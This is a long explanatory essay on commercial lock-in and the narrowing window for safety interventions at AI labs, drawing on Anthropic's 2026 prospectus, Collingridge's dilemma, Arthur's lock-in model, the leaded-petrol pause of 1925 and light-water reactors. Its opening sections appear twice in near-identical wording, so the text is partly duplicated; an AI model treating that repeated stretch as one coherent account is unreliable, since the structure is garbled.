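# Commercial lock-in and the shrinking window for safety interventions at AI companies

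## What commercial lock-in is and how it raises the cost of intervening

Commercial lock-in occurs when a company's users, revenue, contracts, investors and staff shareholdings make it much harder to change course than it was earlier. Economists and historians of technology have studied versions of it in keyboards, railways and cars. It matters for artificial intelligence because the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, warn that their own products could be dangerous. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anyone who takes that warning seriously will want such a company to be able to change course. A lab with no customers can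 do so easily, but by the time the evidence of danger is good enough to act on, the lab may have millions of users, a stock market listing and bills that it can pay only by growing.

A safety intervention is a deliberate act to reduce danger from a company's technology. Four kinds matter here:

- **Leadership change:** the board or the owners replace the person in charge.
- **Pause:** the company temporarily halts the training of new models, their release, or both.
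- **Restructuring:** the company changes its legal form, and with it who controls the company or whose interests its directors must weigh.
- **Withdrawal:** the company removes a product that people already use.

Lock-in affects some of the four interventions more than others. Pausing training leaves current customers with the product they already have, while withdrawing a product disrupts them immediately. Replacing a chief executive is formally easy, but it works only if staff and investors go along with it.

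### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Once the lab releases the model, individuals use it through an app, often for a monthly subscription. Other companies connect their own software to it and pay by the amount of text the model processes. The lab rents most of its computing power from cloud companies, to train the next model and to run the current one.

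Anthropic's prospectus shows how much more the company spends on developing future models than on serving current customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% in a year. About 80% of it came from business customers who pay for what they use. Serving those customers cost $2.4 billion, while computing and infrastructure for developing future models cost $9.7 billion, about four times as much. In the third quarter alone, revenue reached $17.0 billion, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributed the loss to a rush purchase of computing power.

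Training and research are the larger expense on those figures, so pausing training should save money, but only if the lab can get out of its contracts to rent the machines.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is the classic statement of the timing problem. As Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it. Collingridge argued that these two conditions are seldom met at the same time. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

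Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could foresee smog or the harm from leaded fuel. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge concluded that better forecasting was hopeless and that people should instead prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo.

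Croy accepted the problem but doubted that keeping decisions easy to correct would solve it. Doing so means paying for monitoring and spare options, and somebody has to judge how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. I think Croy's better point is that foresight is a matter of degree.

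## What commercial lock-in is and how it raises the cost of intervening

Commercial lock-in occurs when a company's users, revenue, contracts, investors and staff shareholdings make changing course much harder than it was earlier. Economists and historians of technology have studied versions of it in keyboards, railways and cars. It matters for artificial intelligence because the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models, warn that their own products could be dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who takes that warning seriously will want such a company to be able to change course. A lab with no customers can do so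 easily, but by the time the evidence of danger is good enough to act on, the lab may have millions of users, a stock market listing and bills that it can pay only by growing.

A safety intervention is a deliberate act to reduce danger from a company's technology, and four kinds matter here. In a leadership change, the board or the owners replace the person in charge. In a pause, the company temporarily stops training new models, releasing them, or both. A restructuring changes the company's legal form, and with it who controls the company or whose interests its directors must consider. A withdrawal removes a product that people already use. Lock-in affects these interventions differently. A pause in training lets customers keep using the current product, while a withdrawal affects them immediately. Replacing a chief executive is formally very easy, but it works only if enough staff and investors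 go along with it.

### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It then releases the model in two ways. Individuals use it through an app, often for a monthly subscription. Other companies connect their own software to it and pay for the amount of text the model processes. The lab rents most of its computing power from cloud companies, to train the next model and to run the current one.

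*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that revenue rose 1,300% in a year, to $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026. About 80% of it came from business customers who pay for what they use. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, while computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost $9.7 billion, about four times as much. Revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to short-term purchases of computing power.

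By those figures, research is the larger expense, so a pause in training should save money only if the lab can get out of its contracts to rent the machines.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The philosopher Marvin Croy later set out its logic step by step in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must still be able to change it. Collingridge argued that both conditions are seldom met at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints his best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

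Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, decades later, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. Collingridge concluded that trying to forecast better was hopeless. He advised people to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct.

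Croy accepted that the problem was real but doubted that keeping decisions easy to correct would solve it. Doing so costs money, and somebody has to judge how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy's more useful point is that some consequences are easier to foresee than others. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were uncertain, but far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

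AI labs look more like the electric car. They publish long lists of the harms they fear, so the need for change is already visible in Collingridge's sense. But they don't agree on how likely each harm is or when it might come, and a board will rarely give up revenue over a warning without a date or a probability. Governments have had the same difficulty. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* noted in 2023 that no major jurisdiction had banned the research that some experts thought could threaten humanity, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might push the work elsewhere.

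Collingridge's two conditions, adapted to a company, define an intervention window as the period when there is enough evidence to justify an intervention and the company can still carry it out and survive it. Evidence tends to arrive late, and there is no window if the company has already lost the ability to act, which may happen early.

### How the cost rises

A product's dependents are the people and organisations that would lose something if it stopped. Each group of dependents makes intervening harder in a different way, and the evidence is much better for some groups than for others.

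Lock-in starts with users, who build routines around a product and sometimes become fond of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people, lists attachment and reactance among the mechanisms likely to shape AI's spread. Reactance is the resistance people put up when somebody takes away a freedom they had. Jedlička proposed these mechanisms from social theory and past technologies and did not measure them, so they give a reason to expect protest if a company withdraws a product, but they don't show how much to expect.

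A business that builds a model into its own software has more to undo, because its programmers write instructions for the model, test how it behaves and design other systems to fit. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes software projects in which AI agents write the code and also work from the specifications, tests and logs. A company in that position relies on AI systems to maintain its software as well as to run it. Schieferdecker expects this to create new economic and technical path dependencies, in which early and sometimes accidental choices limit later ones.

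Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported. These customers are less locked in, since a business that can switch suppliers easily loses less when one of them withdraws a model. But their freedom to leave makes a pause riskier for the lab, because they may not come back and the lab must still pay its own suppliers. Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. Those contracts would steady its income through a pause in training, but they would presumably also make it harder to withdraw a model, since the company would have promised the service.

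Computing contracts are the best-documented channel of commercial lock-in. By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

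The total overstates how locked in Anthropic is. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which used a slightly earlier version of the filing, classed $213.8 billion of the total as subject to conditions or termination rights. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and its November listing raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

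If Anthropic stopped selling all its products, the $131 billion would last roughly eighteen months, and the money from the listing would stretch this to a little over two years. This crude estimate assumes that the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, so the bills would average about $117 billion a year after that. It also leaves out wages and every other cost, and assumes that no lender panics. Even so, the contracts make an open-ended withdrawal of every product ruinous, while a pause of some months in training, with existing models still on sale, looks affordable.

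Outside investors have limited direct power over Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects and removes the majority of the board. The founders' vehicle has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and the shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry almost no votes. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply order the company to keep selling. They have influence because a lab with bills of this size may have to raise more money, and investors can decline to provide it.

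Some investors also depend on the AI companies they fund. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by June 2026 and committed up to $25 billion more, and Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the preceding quarter to Anthropic. Amazon also sells Anthropic computing power. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, anyone who owns its shares depends on it too. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

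Staff who own shares lose money when an intervention lowers the company's value. They can also leave for a rival, which in practice gives them an informal veto. Anthropic plans to give employees a formal vote on certain limited matters through a special class of share. Mowshowitz interpreted this to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, people with a financial interest in growth can help overrule a body that is supposed to have no such interest. But employees may care more about the lab's dangers than outsiders do, so they would not necessarily use their influence to oppose an intervention.

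Governments are unusual among the customers that depend on AI companies because they can retaliate. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The government's reliance on Anthropic did not prevent the order to its agencies. Anthropic still faced consequences for limiting the use of its models, and it warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

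### Competitive pressure is a separate force

The fear that rivals will overtake a lab if it slows down is competitive pressure, though people often call it lock-in. Even a company with no customers can feel it. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus gives a clear example in two statements that a start-up with no revenue could also make. Anthropic says it will not slow the development of frontier models on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

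Commercial lock-in is separate from competitive pressure. If every rival stopped on the same day, the competitive pressure would disappear, but Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers $70.7 billion over the year, and its customers would still have software that calls on Claude. An agreement between labs could therefore remove the fear of being overtaken without reducing what they owe. Shorter computing contracts would reduce what they owe but not the fear of being overtaken.

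In practice, competition and lock-in reinforce each other. Because customers can leave without notice, a company quickly loses income when a rival builds a better model, and it needs that income for its fixed payments. Lock-in therefore makes the competitive pressure to advance capabilities harder to resist. Mills reported that Anthropic admitted its success depends on building the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

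### Arthur's model of an early lead

Competition is fiercest where a temporary lead can become permanent. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how that can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model relies on increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars have just arrived and nobody cares which side of the road to use. Once enough drivers happen to use one side, everyone else has good reason to join them, and small inducements to switch no longer work.

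In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Each chooses technology A or technology B, whichever is worth more to that buyer at that moment, and keeps it. Half of them naturally lean towards A and half towards B. Take a buyer who values A at 10 and B at 14, and who gains 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the technology chosen. This buyer takes the less-liked A when

10 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) > 14 + 0.1 × (adopters of B),

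that is, when A leads by more than 40 adopters. The general rule, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives, is to divide the difference in liking by the gain per adopter: (14 − 10) / 0.1 = 40. With 100 adopters each, A is worth 20 and B is worth 24, so the buyer takes B. With 141 adopters of A and 100 of B, A is worth 24.1 and B still 24. From then on this buyer and everyone like them chooses A. The buyers who preferred A all along do so too, and the lead can only grow.

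A's quality need not have caused this. If the other half of the buyers have the same preferences in reverse, each new buyer is equally likely to increase or reduce A's lead until one technology is more than 40 buyers ahead. If the two technologies start level, each is equally likely to win, and the contest lasts more than 1,600 buyers on average. A technology that gets 20 buyers ahead by chance wins about three times in four.

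In the model, correction also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 41, a subsidy of just over 0.1 per buyer would bring the B-leaning buyers back to B. When A leads by 500, the subsidy must exceed 46, more than three times what those buyers originally thought B was worth. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has locked in.

Technology companies applied this lesson. Arthur's page, *W. Brian Arthur*, quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that the company launched the programming language Java on the basis of Arthur's ideas. Belief in increasing returns creates competitive pressure, because a firm that holds it will rush to get ahead in the hope of becoming hard to dislodge.

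Arthur's result should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, his model describes a market stuck with a technology, whereas the worry about labs is that a company gets stuck on a course of action. Second, buyers in the model never switch, and nobody owns the technologies or can cut their prices to compete, but AI customers do switch. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off, and economists dispute whether history supports the model. The case for lock-in at AI companies does not depend on Arthur's model, however, because a lab can be deeply in debt to its suppliers without having locked in a single customer.

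### The window in numbers

An invented example shows how the two conditions of the window interact. Suppose a lab's product might cause $2 billion of harm, which an intervention would certainly prevent. Over four half-years, evidence raises the lab's estimate of the probability of harm from 1% to 40%, while new customers and contracts triple the cost of intervening every half-year. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected harm (its probability times its size) exceeds the cost.

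| Half-year | Belief in the harm | Cost of intervening | Expected harm if the harm stays at $2bn | Expected harm if the harm triples each period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | $50m | $20m | $20m |
| 2 | 10% | $150m | $200m | $600m |
| 3 | 20% | $450m | $400m | $3,600m |
| 4 | 40% | $1,350m | $800m | $21,600m |

If the harm stays at $2 billion, intervening is worth the cost only in the second half-year. Before that, the evidence is too weak. Afterwards, the belief keeps doubling, but the cost triples. The belief needed to justify acting rises from 2.5% in the first half-year to 7.5%, then 22.5%, then 67.5%. If a board waited another six months for firmer evidence, it would get that evidence, but intervening would no longer be worth the cost.

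This simple form of the lock-in argument assumes that the potential harm stays fixed as the cost of intervening grows, which is often wrong. More users usually mean more people whom a fault can hurt. If the harm triples each period along with the cost, the expected benefit of intervening exceeds the cost from the second half-year on, by a wider margin each time. The probability one must assign to the harm to justify intervening stays at 2.5% throughout. Growth therefore need not remove the justification for intervening when the danger grows with sales. Some dangers do not grow with sales, such as a model that gets out of control during training, before anyone has bought it.

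Growth can leave a company unable to afford an intervention. Suppose the same lab has access to $400 million. It can afford to intervene in the second half-year but not in the third, even though, in the version where the harm triples, the expected harm is by then eight times the cost of intervening. If its reserves also triple, it can still pay. A company's ability to intervene therefore depends largely on whether its means grow as fast as its obligations, and Anthropic's $131 billion shows that they sometimes do.

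Besides money, this ability requires someone who has the legal authority to order the intervention and wants to use it, and enough staff willing to carry it out. The company bears the cost of intervening while most of the harm falls on other people, so directors who counted only the company's own losses would reject interventions that the table shows to be worthwhile. The following cases, from leaded petrol in the 1920s to the AI labs of 2026, test whether companies keep the ability to act once they succeed commercially.

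## Leaded petrol: the sales halt of 1925 and the phase-out fifty years later

In May 1925, after 27 months of sales, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation stopped selling its lead additive for American petrol until scientists could judge whether it was safe. Sales resumed in 1926, and some American cars were still burning leaded petrol seventy years later. The pause came early, the company survived it, and the danger turned out to be real, so the pause should have worked if commercial lock-in is what defeats safety interventions.

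### A cheap cure for engine knock

An engine gets more work out of its fuel when it compresses the petrol and air harder before the spark. Under this higher compression, ordinary petrol burns too violently. The result is called knock, a noise that drivers disliked and a process that could damage the engine. General Motors had been looking for a cure since 1916. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) dates the discovery to 9 December 1921, when researchers at the company's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol prevented knock.

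A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of petrol. The researchers knew of other cures for engine knock, including benzene and a blend with 10–20% alcohol, but they expected lead to make more money. Thomas Midgley, who managed the laboratory, calculated in 1923 that it could take a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. In 1925, when the fuel was under attack, he told chemists that no other available material would work. Company memos that Kovarik collected show that Midgley and his colleagues knew this was false.

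The harm from lead in petrol, unforeseeable in Collingridge's 1908 example, could be foreseen by 1922. In October of that year, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the U.S. Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, traces what happened next. The head of the division that would have investigated the danger opposed an investigation, partly because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry data. Midgley then admitted to the Surgeon General, who ran the Service, that nobody had collected any experimental data. General Motors later paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the danger, under a contract that by August 1924 gave Ethyl a veto over what the Bureau published.

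### Deaths at the plants and a voluntary halt

In the last week of October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey. Rosner and Markowitz count another 35 with tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms, out of 49 people in that part of the plant. Workers had already died at Dayton and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. All of these workers had handled the concentrated additive, which is far more dangerous than the treated petrol. New York City, Philadelphia and several states still banned the petrol, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years.

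Ethyl stopped distribution on 5 May 1925, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). By then distributors had supplied about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. According to the Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), E. W. Webb of Ethyl told delegates that the company's board had made the decision by itself after hearing that prominent scientists disagreed about the hazard. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, told them on 20 May that no federal law gave the Service jurisdiction, so Lewis (1985) is mistaken in *Lead Poisoning* to credit him with suspending sales. Because the halt was voluntary, Ethyl could also decide when to end it.

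Two public health experts, Matthias Nicoll and Haven Emerson, proposed that distribution should stop until an expert committee had reported. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl and had called the additive an "apparent gift of God", was inclined to agree that carrying on would be a mistake. But he objected "most strenuously to this conference taking such action", and Webb thought it unfair to force on the company something it would do voluntarily. The delegates dropped the proposal. They unanimously asked for a committee of seven and endorsed Ethyl's decision to stop "temporarily", without setting conditions for resuming sales. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group, got them to add that only public money should pay for the investigation, though Cumming could promise only to do his best to find it.

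Ethyl could halt sales because few people needed its product yet. Manufacturers had designed the cars of 1925 for ordinary petrol, and Ethyl's owners, General Motors and Standard Oil, had other large businesses. The Navy was one of the few users that depended on leaded petrol, and its representative told the conference that it had no other satisfactory aviation fuel.

### What the committee could learn from 252 men

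The committee had about seven months, so starting a new group on leaded petrol would have given it only a few months of data. It looked instead for people who had already used the fuel for a long time, and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some customers still had stocks of the additive. Public Health Service doctors examined 252 men in five groups, looking mainly for lead in their stools and for stippled (spotted) red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

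| Group | Men | What the tests showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | A little lead; 12% had stippled cells |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and petrol-station workers, unleaded | 21 | Somewhat more lead and stippling than the drivers |
| Garage and petrol-station workers, leaded | 57 | More again; 15% had at least 0.3 mg of lead per gram of stool ash |
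| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | Over 80% exceeded 0.3 mg; over 90% had stippled cells |

In the committee's study, one doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, and nobody who ran the later tests knew which group he belonged to. The tests detected lead poisoning among the factory workers, which showed that the methods worked. Among the men who drove on leaded petrol or handled it, the doctors found no clear case. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that the states regulated it properly.

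That was a fair reading of the results, but the study was too small to rule out uncommon conditions. By a common rule of thumb, if a condition does not appear in a sample, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. For the 134 men in the two leaded-petrol groups, that is about 2%. The median man had used the fuel for only about two years, and lead builds up slowly. The committee examined no women or children.

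Its idea of how much lead would reach the street was weaker still. Kovarik reports that one member estimated the public's exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. An engine cannot store lead indefinitely, and independent researchers measured far higher levels in the 1960s.

The members knew most of this. They wrote that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead might in time cause poisoning or chronic disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

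A second public conference adopted the report unanimously two days after the members signed it. Production had stopped for a little over nine months in all. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), a *Daily Worker* article that was somewhat sarcastic about the investigation, reported that by September 1926 big signs at Standard Oil's filling stations were announcing Ethyl's return.

### Ethyl takes over the research

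The government did not continue the study. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, took over the research. He said in 1928 that since there was no sign of immediate danger, further work should go on "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the Service's supervision. His own study found no evidence of a hazard.

Kehoe also ran an industry-funded university laboratory in Cincinnati that dominated lead research for about forty years. He taught that some lead in the body was natural and that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. Doctors used that figure to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. Few other researchers could challenge him. When Randolph Byers linked lead poisoning to behaviour problems in 20 children in 1943, lead industry officials offered to support his research and, after he refused, threatened to sue.

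Meanwhile the country came to depend on the fuel. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". According to Kovarik, 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. Lewis credits the additive with making possible the high-compression engines that dominated the American car industry until the early 1970s. Refiners could have improved petrol without lead by cracking heavy oil into better fuel or blending in alcohol or benzene, but cheap lead presumably gave them less reason to invest in these methods.

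Official limits followed the industry's practice. In 1927 the Surgeon General set a voluntary maximum of three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, which was already the most that any refiner used. The industry later asked for a higher limit, and a new committee considered the request in January 1959. In the *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (U.S. Public Health Service, 1959), its members complained that they lacked the medical data for a conclusive answer and regretted that nobody had carried out the studies recommended in 1926. After receiving the report, the Ethyl Corporation (1959) told its customers they could use up to four cubic centimetres.

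### Why nobody reopened the question

Ordinary commercial interest explains why sales resumed in 1926 better than lock-in does. There was very little lock-in at the time, and Ethyl had just shown that it could stop selling. The owners expected large profits, played down the alternatives and sought control over the early research. A company can do all of that before it has any customers, so commercial interest would have played much the same role however early the pause had come.

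The weakness of the evidence mattered too. Lewis argues that scientists could not prove harm from car exhaust until very recently, and *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that the ability to measure small amounts of lead became widespread only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On that view, the committee's decision was reasonable and later researchers lacked the tools to prove harm. This explanation is probably right about harm to children. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked lead to poor school performance only in the 1970s, using teeth from 2,500 children and statistical controls that nobody had in 1926.

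It is less convincing about garage workers. The 1925 tests showed that these men were storing lead, and that the more heavily exposed men were storing more. Repeating the tests on the same men in 1930 and 1935 would have shown whether the lead kept accumulating. This required no new science, only a modest budget and someone assigned to do it. The committee could recommend such work but not order it, and it approved the sale of leaded petrol before anyone had agreed to fund the tests.

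So the most important failure was probably that nobody independent had a duty to keep studying the fuel's safety, which left commercial interest to determine who did. This also made the pause harmful in one respect, because a pause without continued study can lead people to treat an open question as settled. Before the pause, the fuel had no credible safety study behind it. Afterwards, it had the approval of seven eminent scientists, and the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an editorial headed "Ethyl gasoline given clean bill thus far".

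### The phase-out

The challenge eventually came from outside medicine, from the geochemist Clair Patterson. He had been measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth and kept finding that modern lead contaminated his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. They failed to refute it, but Patterson lost research funding because of the paper.

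The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the government the power it had lacked in 1925. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on lead in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an insider's account, recalls that few studies had been published and that the agency struggled to find scientists who would support the rule in public. But the agency read the law as allowing it to regulate without irrefutable proof of harm. Ethyl sued, and a panel of appeals judges set the rule aside in 1974. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary. Regulators could now act on a serious risk, which required much less evidence than the 1926 committee's test of whether there were good grounds for a ban.

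The limits then tightened in steps, which Lewis and Kovarik set out:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1973 | EPA orders refiners to cut lead from about 2 grams per gallon, averaged over all their petrol, to 0.5 grams by 1979 |
| 1980 | The 0.5-gram average takes effect, after delays from litigation |
| October 1982 | EPA sets a new limit of 1.1 grams for each gallon of leaded petrol |
| 1 July 1985 | That limit falls to 0.5 grams |
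| 1 January 1986 | It falls again, to 0.1 grams |
| 1 January 1996 | The Clean Air Act bans leaded petrol for road vehicles |

Around the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996 the average had fallen to 3.6, and blood lead also fell in other countries as they phased out leaded petrol. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA study estimating that lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

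Dependence on leaded petrol was real, but ending it cost much less than the industry's defenders had predicted. In the 1950s the Air Pollution Foundation, which Kovarik calls only "ostensibly independent", reported that replacing lead would be prohibitively expensive. When the World Bank recommended a global phase-out in 1996, it estimated the health care savings at more than ten times the cost of the alternatives.

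The phase-out became possible partly because of health evidence and partly because carmakers' interests changed. The 1970 Act also required 90% cuts in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel, and General Motors decided that the best way to achieve them was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that uses platinum to clean the gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so from the 1975 model year carmakers needed filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. Carmakers had been among the most powerful companies that depended on leaded petrol, and now they had a reason to want it gone. General Motors had also sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the additive.

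The converter also made the change gradual. New cars took unleaded petrol, while old ones kept using leaded until their owners scrapped them. Leaded fuel fell from about 40% of sales in 1985 to 0.6% in 1995, so few drivers still used it by the time of the ban. This was much easier than cutting off every existing car at once, but it took more than twenty years, during which children went on breathing lead.

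Other countries took longer, and the last sales of leaded petrol for road use ended in August 2021, according to *Getting the Lead Out*. Piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel. The Navy said in 1925 that it had no other satisfactory fuel for them.

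## Nuclear reactors and keyboards: does an early lead really lock a technology in?

The makers of leaded petrol chose it for profit, and luck had little to do with how long it lasted. Economists who study lock-in have been more interested in cases where a technology seems to have won by accident. The two best known are the light-water nuclear reactor and the QWERTY keyboard, which became standard examples of Arthur's model, in which a small early lead can decide a market. If the examples hold up, an industry can get stuck with a bad choice that nobody made deliberately. Critics have attacked the keyboard story in particular, and their objections help to settle when a choice that persists is a mistake.

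### How a submarine engine became the standard power reactor

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, and a coolant carries the heat away. Most reactors also need a moderator, a material that slows the particles that split the atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. In the 1950s Britain and France favoured reactors with a gas coolant and a graphite moderator, while Canada developed one that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

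The US Navy wanted an engine small enough for a submarine, and a water-cooled reactor is compact. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the programme, also tried liquid sodium as a coolant, but it leaked, and the Navy went back to water. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955 with a reactor built by Westinghouse. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team and Westinghouse adapted a design meant for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) attributes the later dominance of light-water reactors largely to the Navy's early adoption and development of them.

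Public money enlarged the head start. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after World War II and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40% of the Commission's research budget. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as the Commission spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain.

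The manufacturers then subsidised their customers. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, so the electricity company bore little of the risk of rising costs. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms and lost a lot of money on them. But the low prices persuaded other electricity companies that nuclear power had become competitive, and in 1966 and 1967 they ordered roughly fifty more reactors, mostly at their own risk.

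An invented example shows how experience with one design can keep out a better one. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, and the cost falls by 10% each time the number of plants doubles. After sixteen have been built, the next costs about 65. A rival design that is 20% cheaper at the same level of experience would cost 80 for its first plant, so a company that wants a single plant buys light water. The rival would become cheaper at its fifth plant, but a company would have to order thirteen to recover the extra cost of the early ones, and few electricity companies needed that many.

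*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, summarises a later model of Cowan's in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Buyers therefore keep choosing the one they know. A planner who counted the value of experimenting would try the alternatives for longer and might avoid settling on the wrong one.

American nuclear plants became more expensive to build from the late 1960s onwards. Buyers had already placed their orders by then, expecting costs to fall as builders gained experience, but most of those savings never came.

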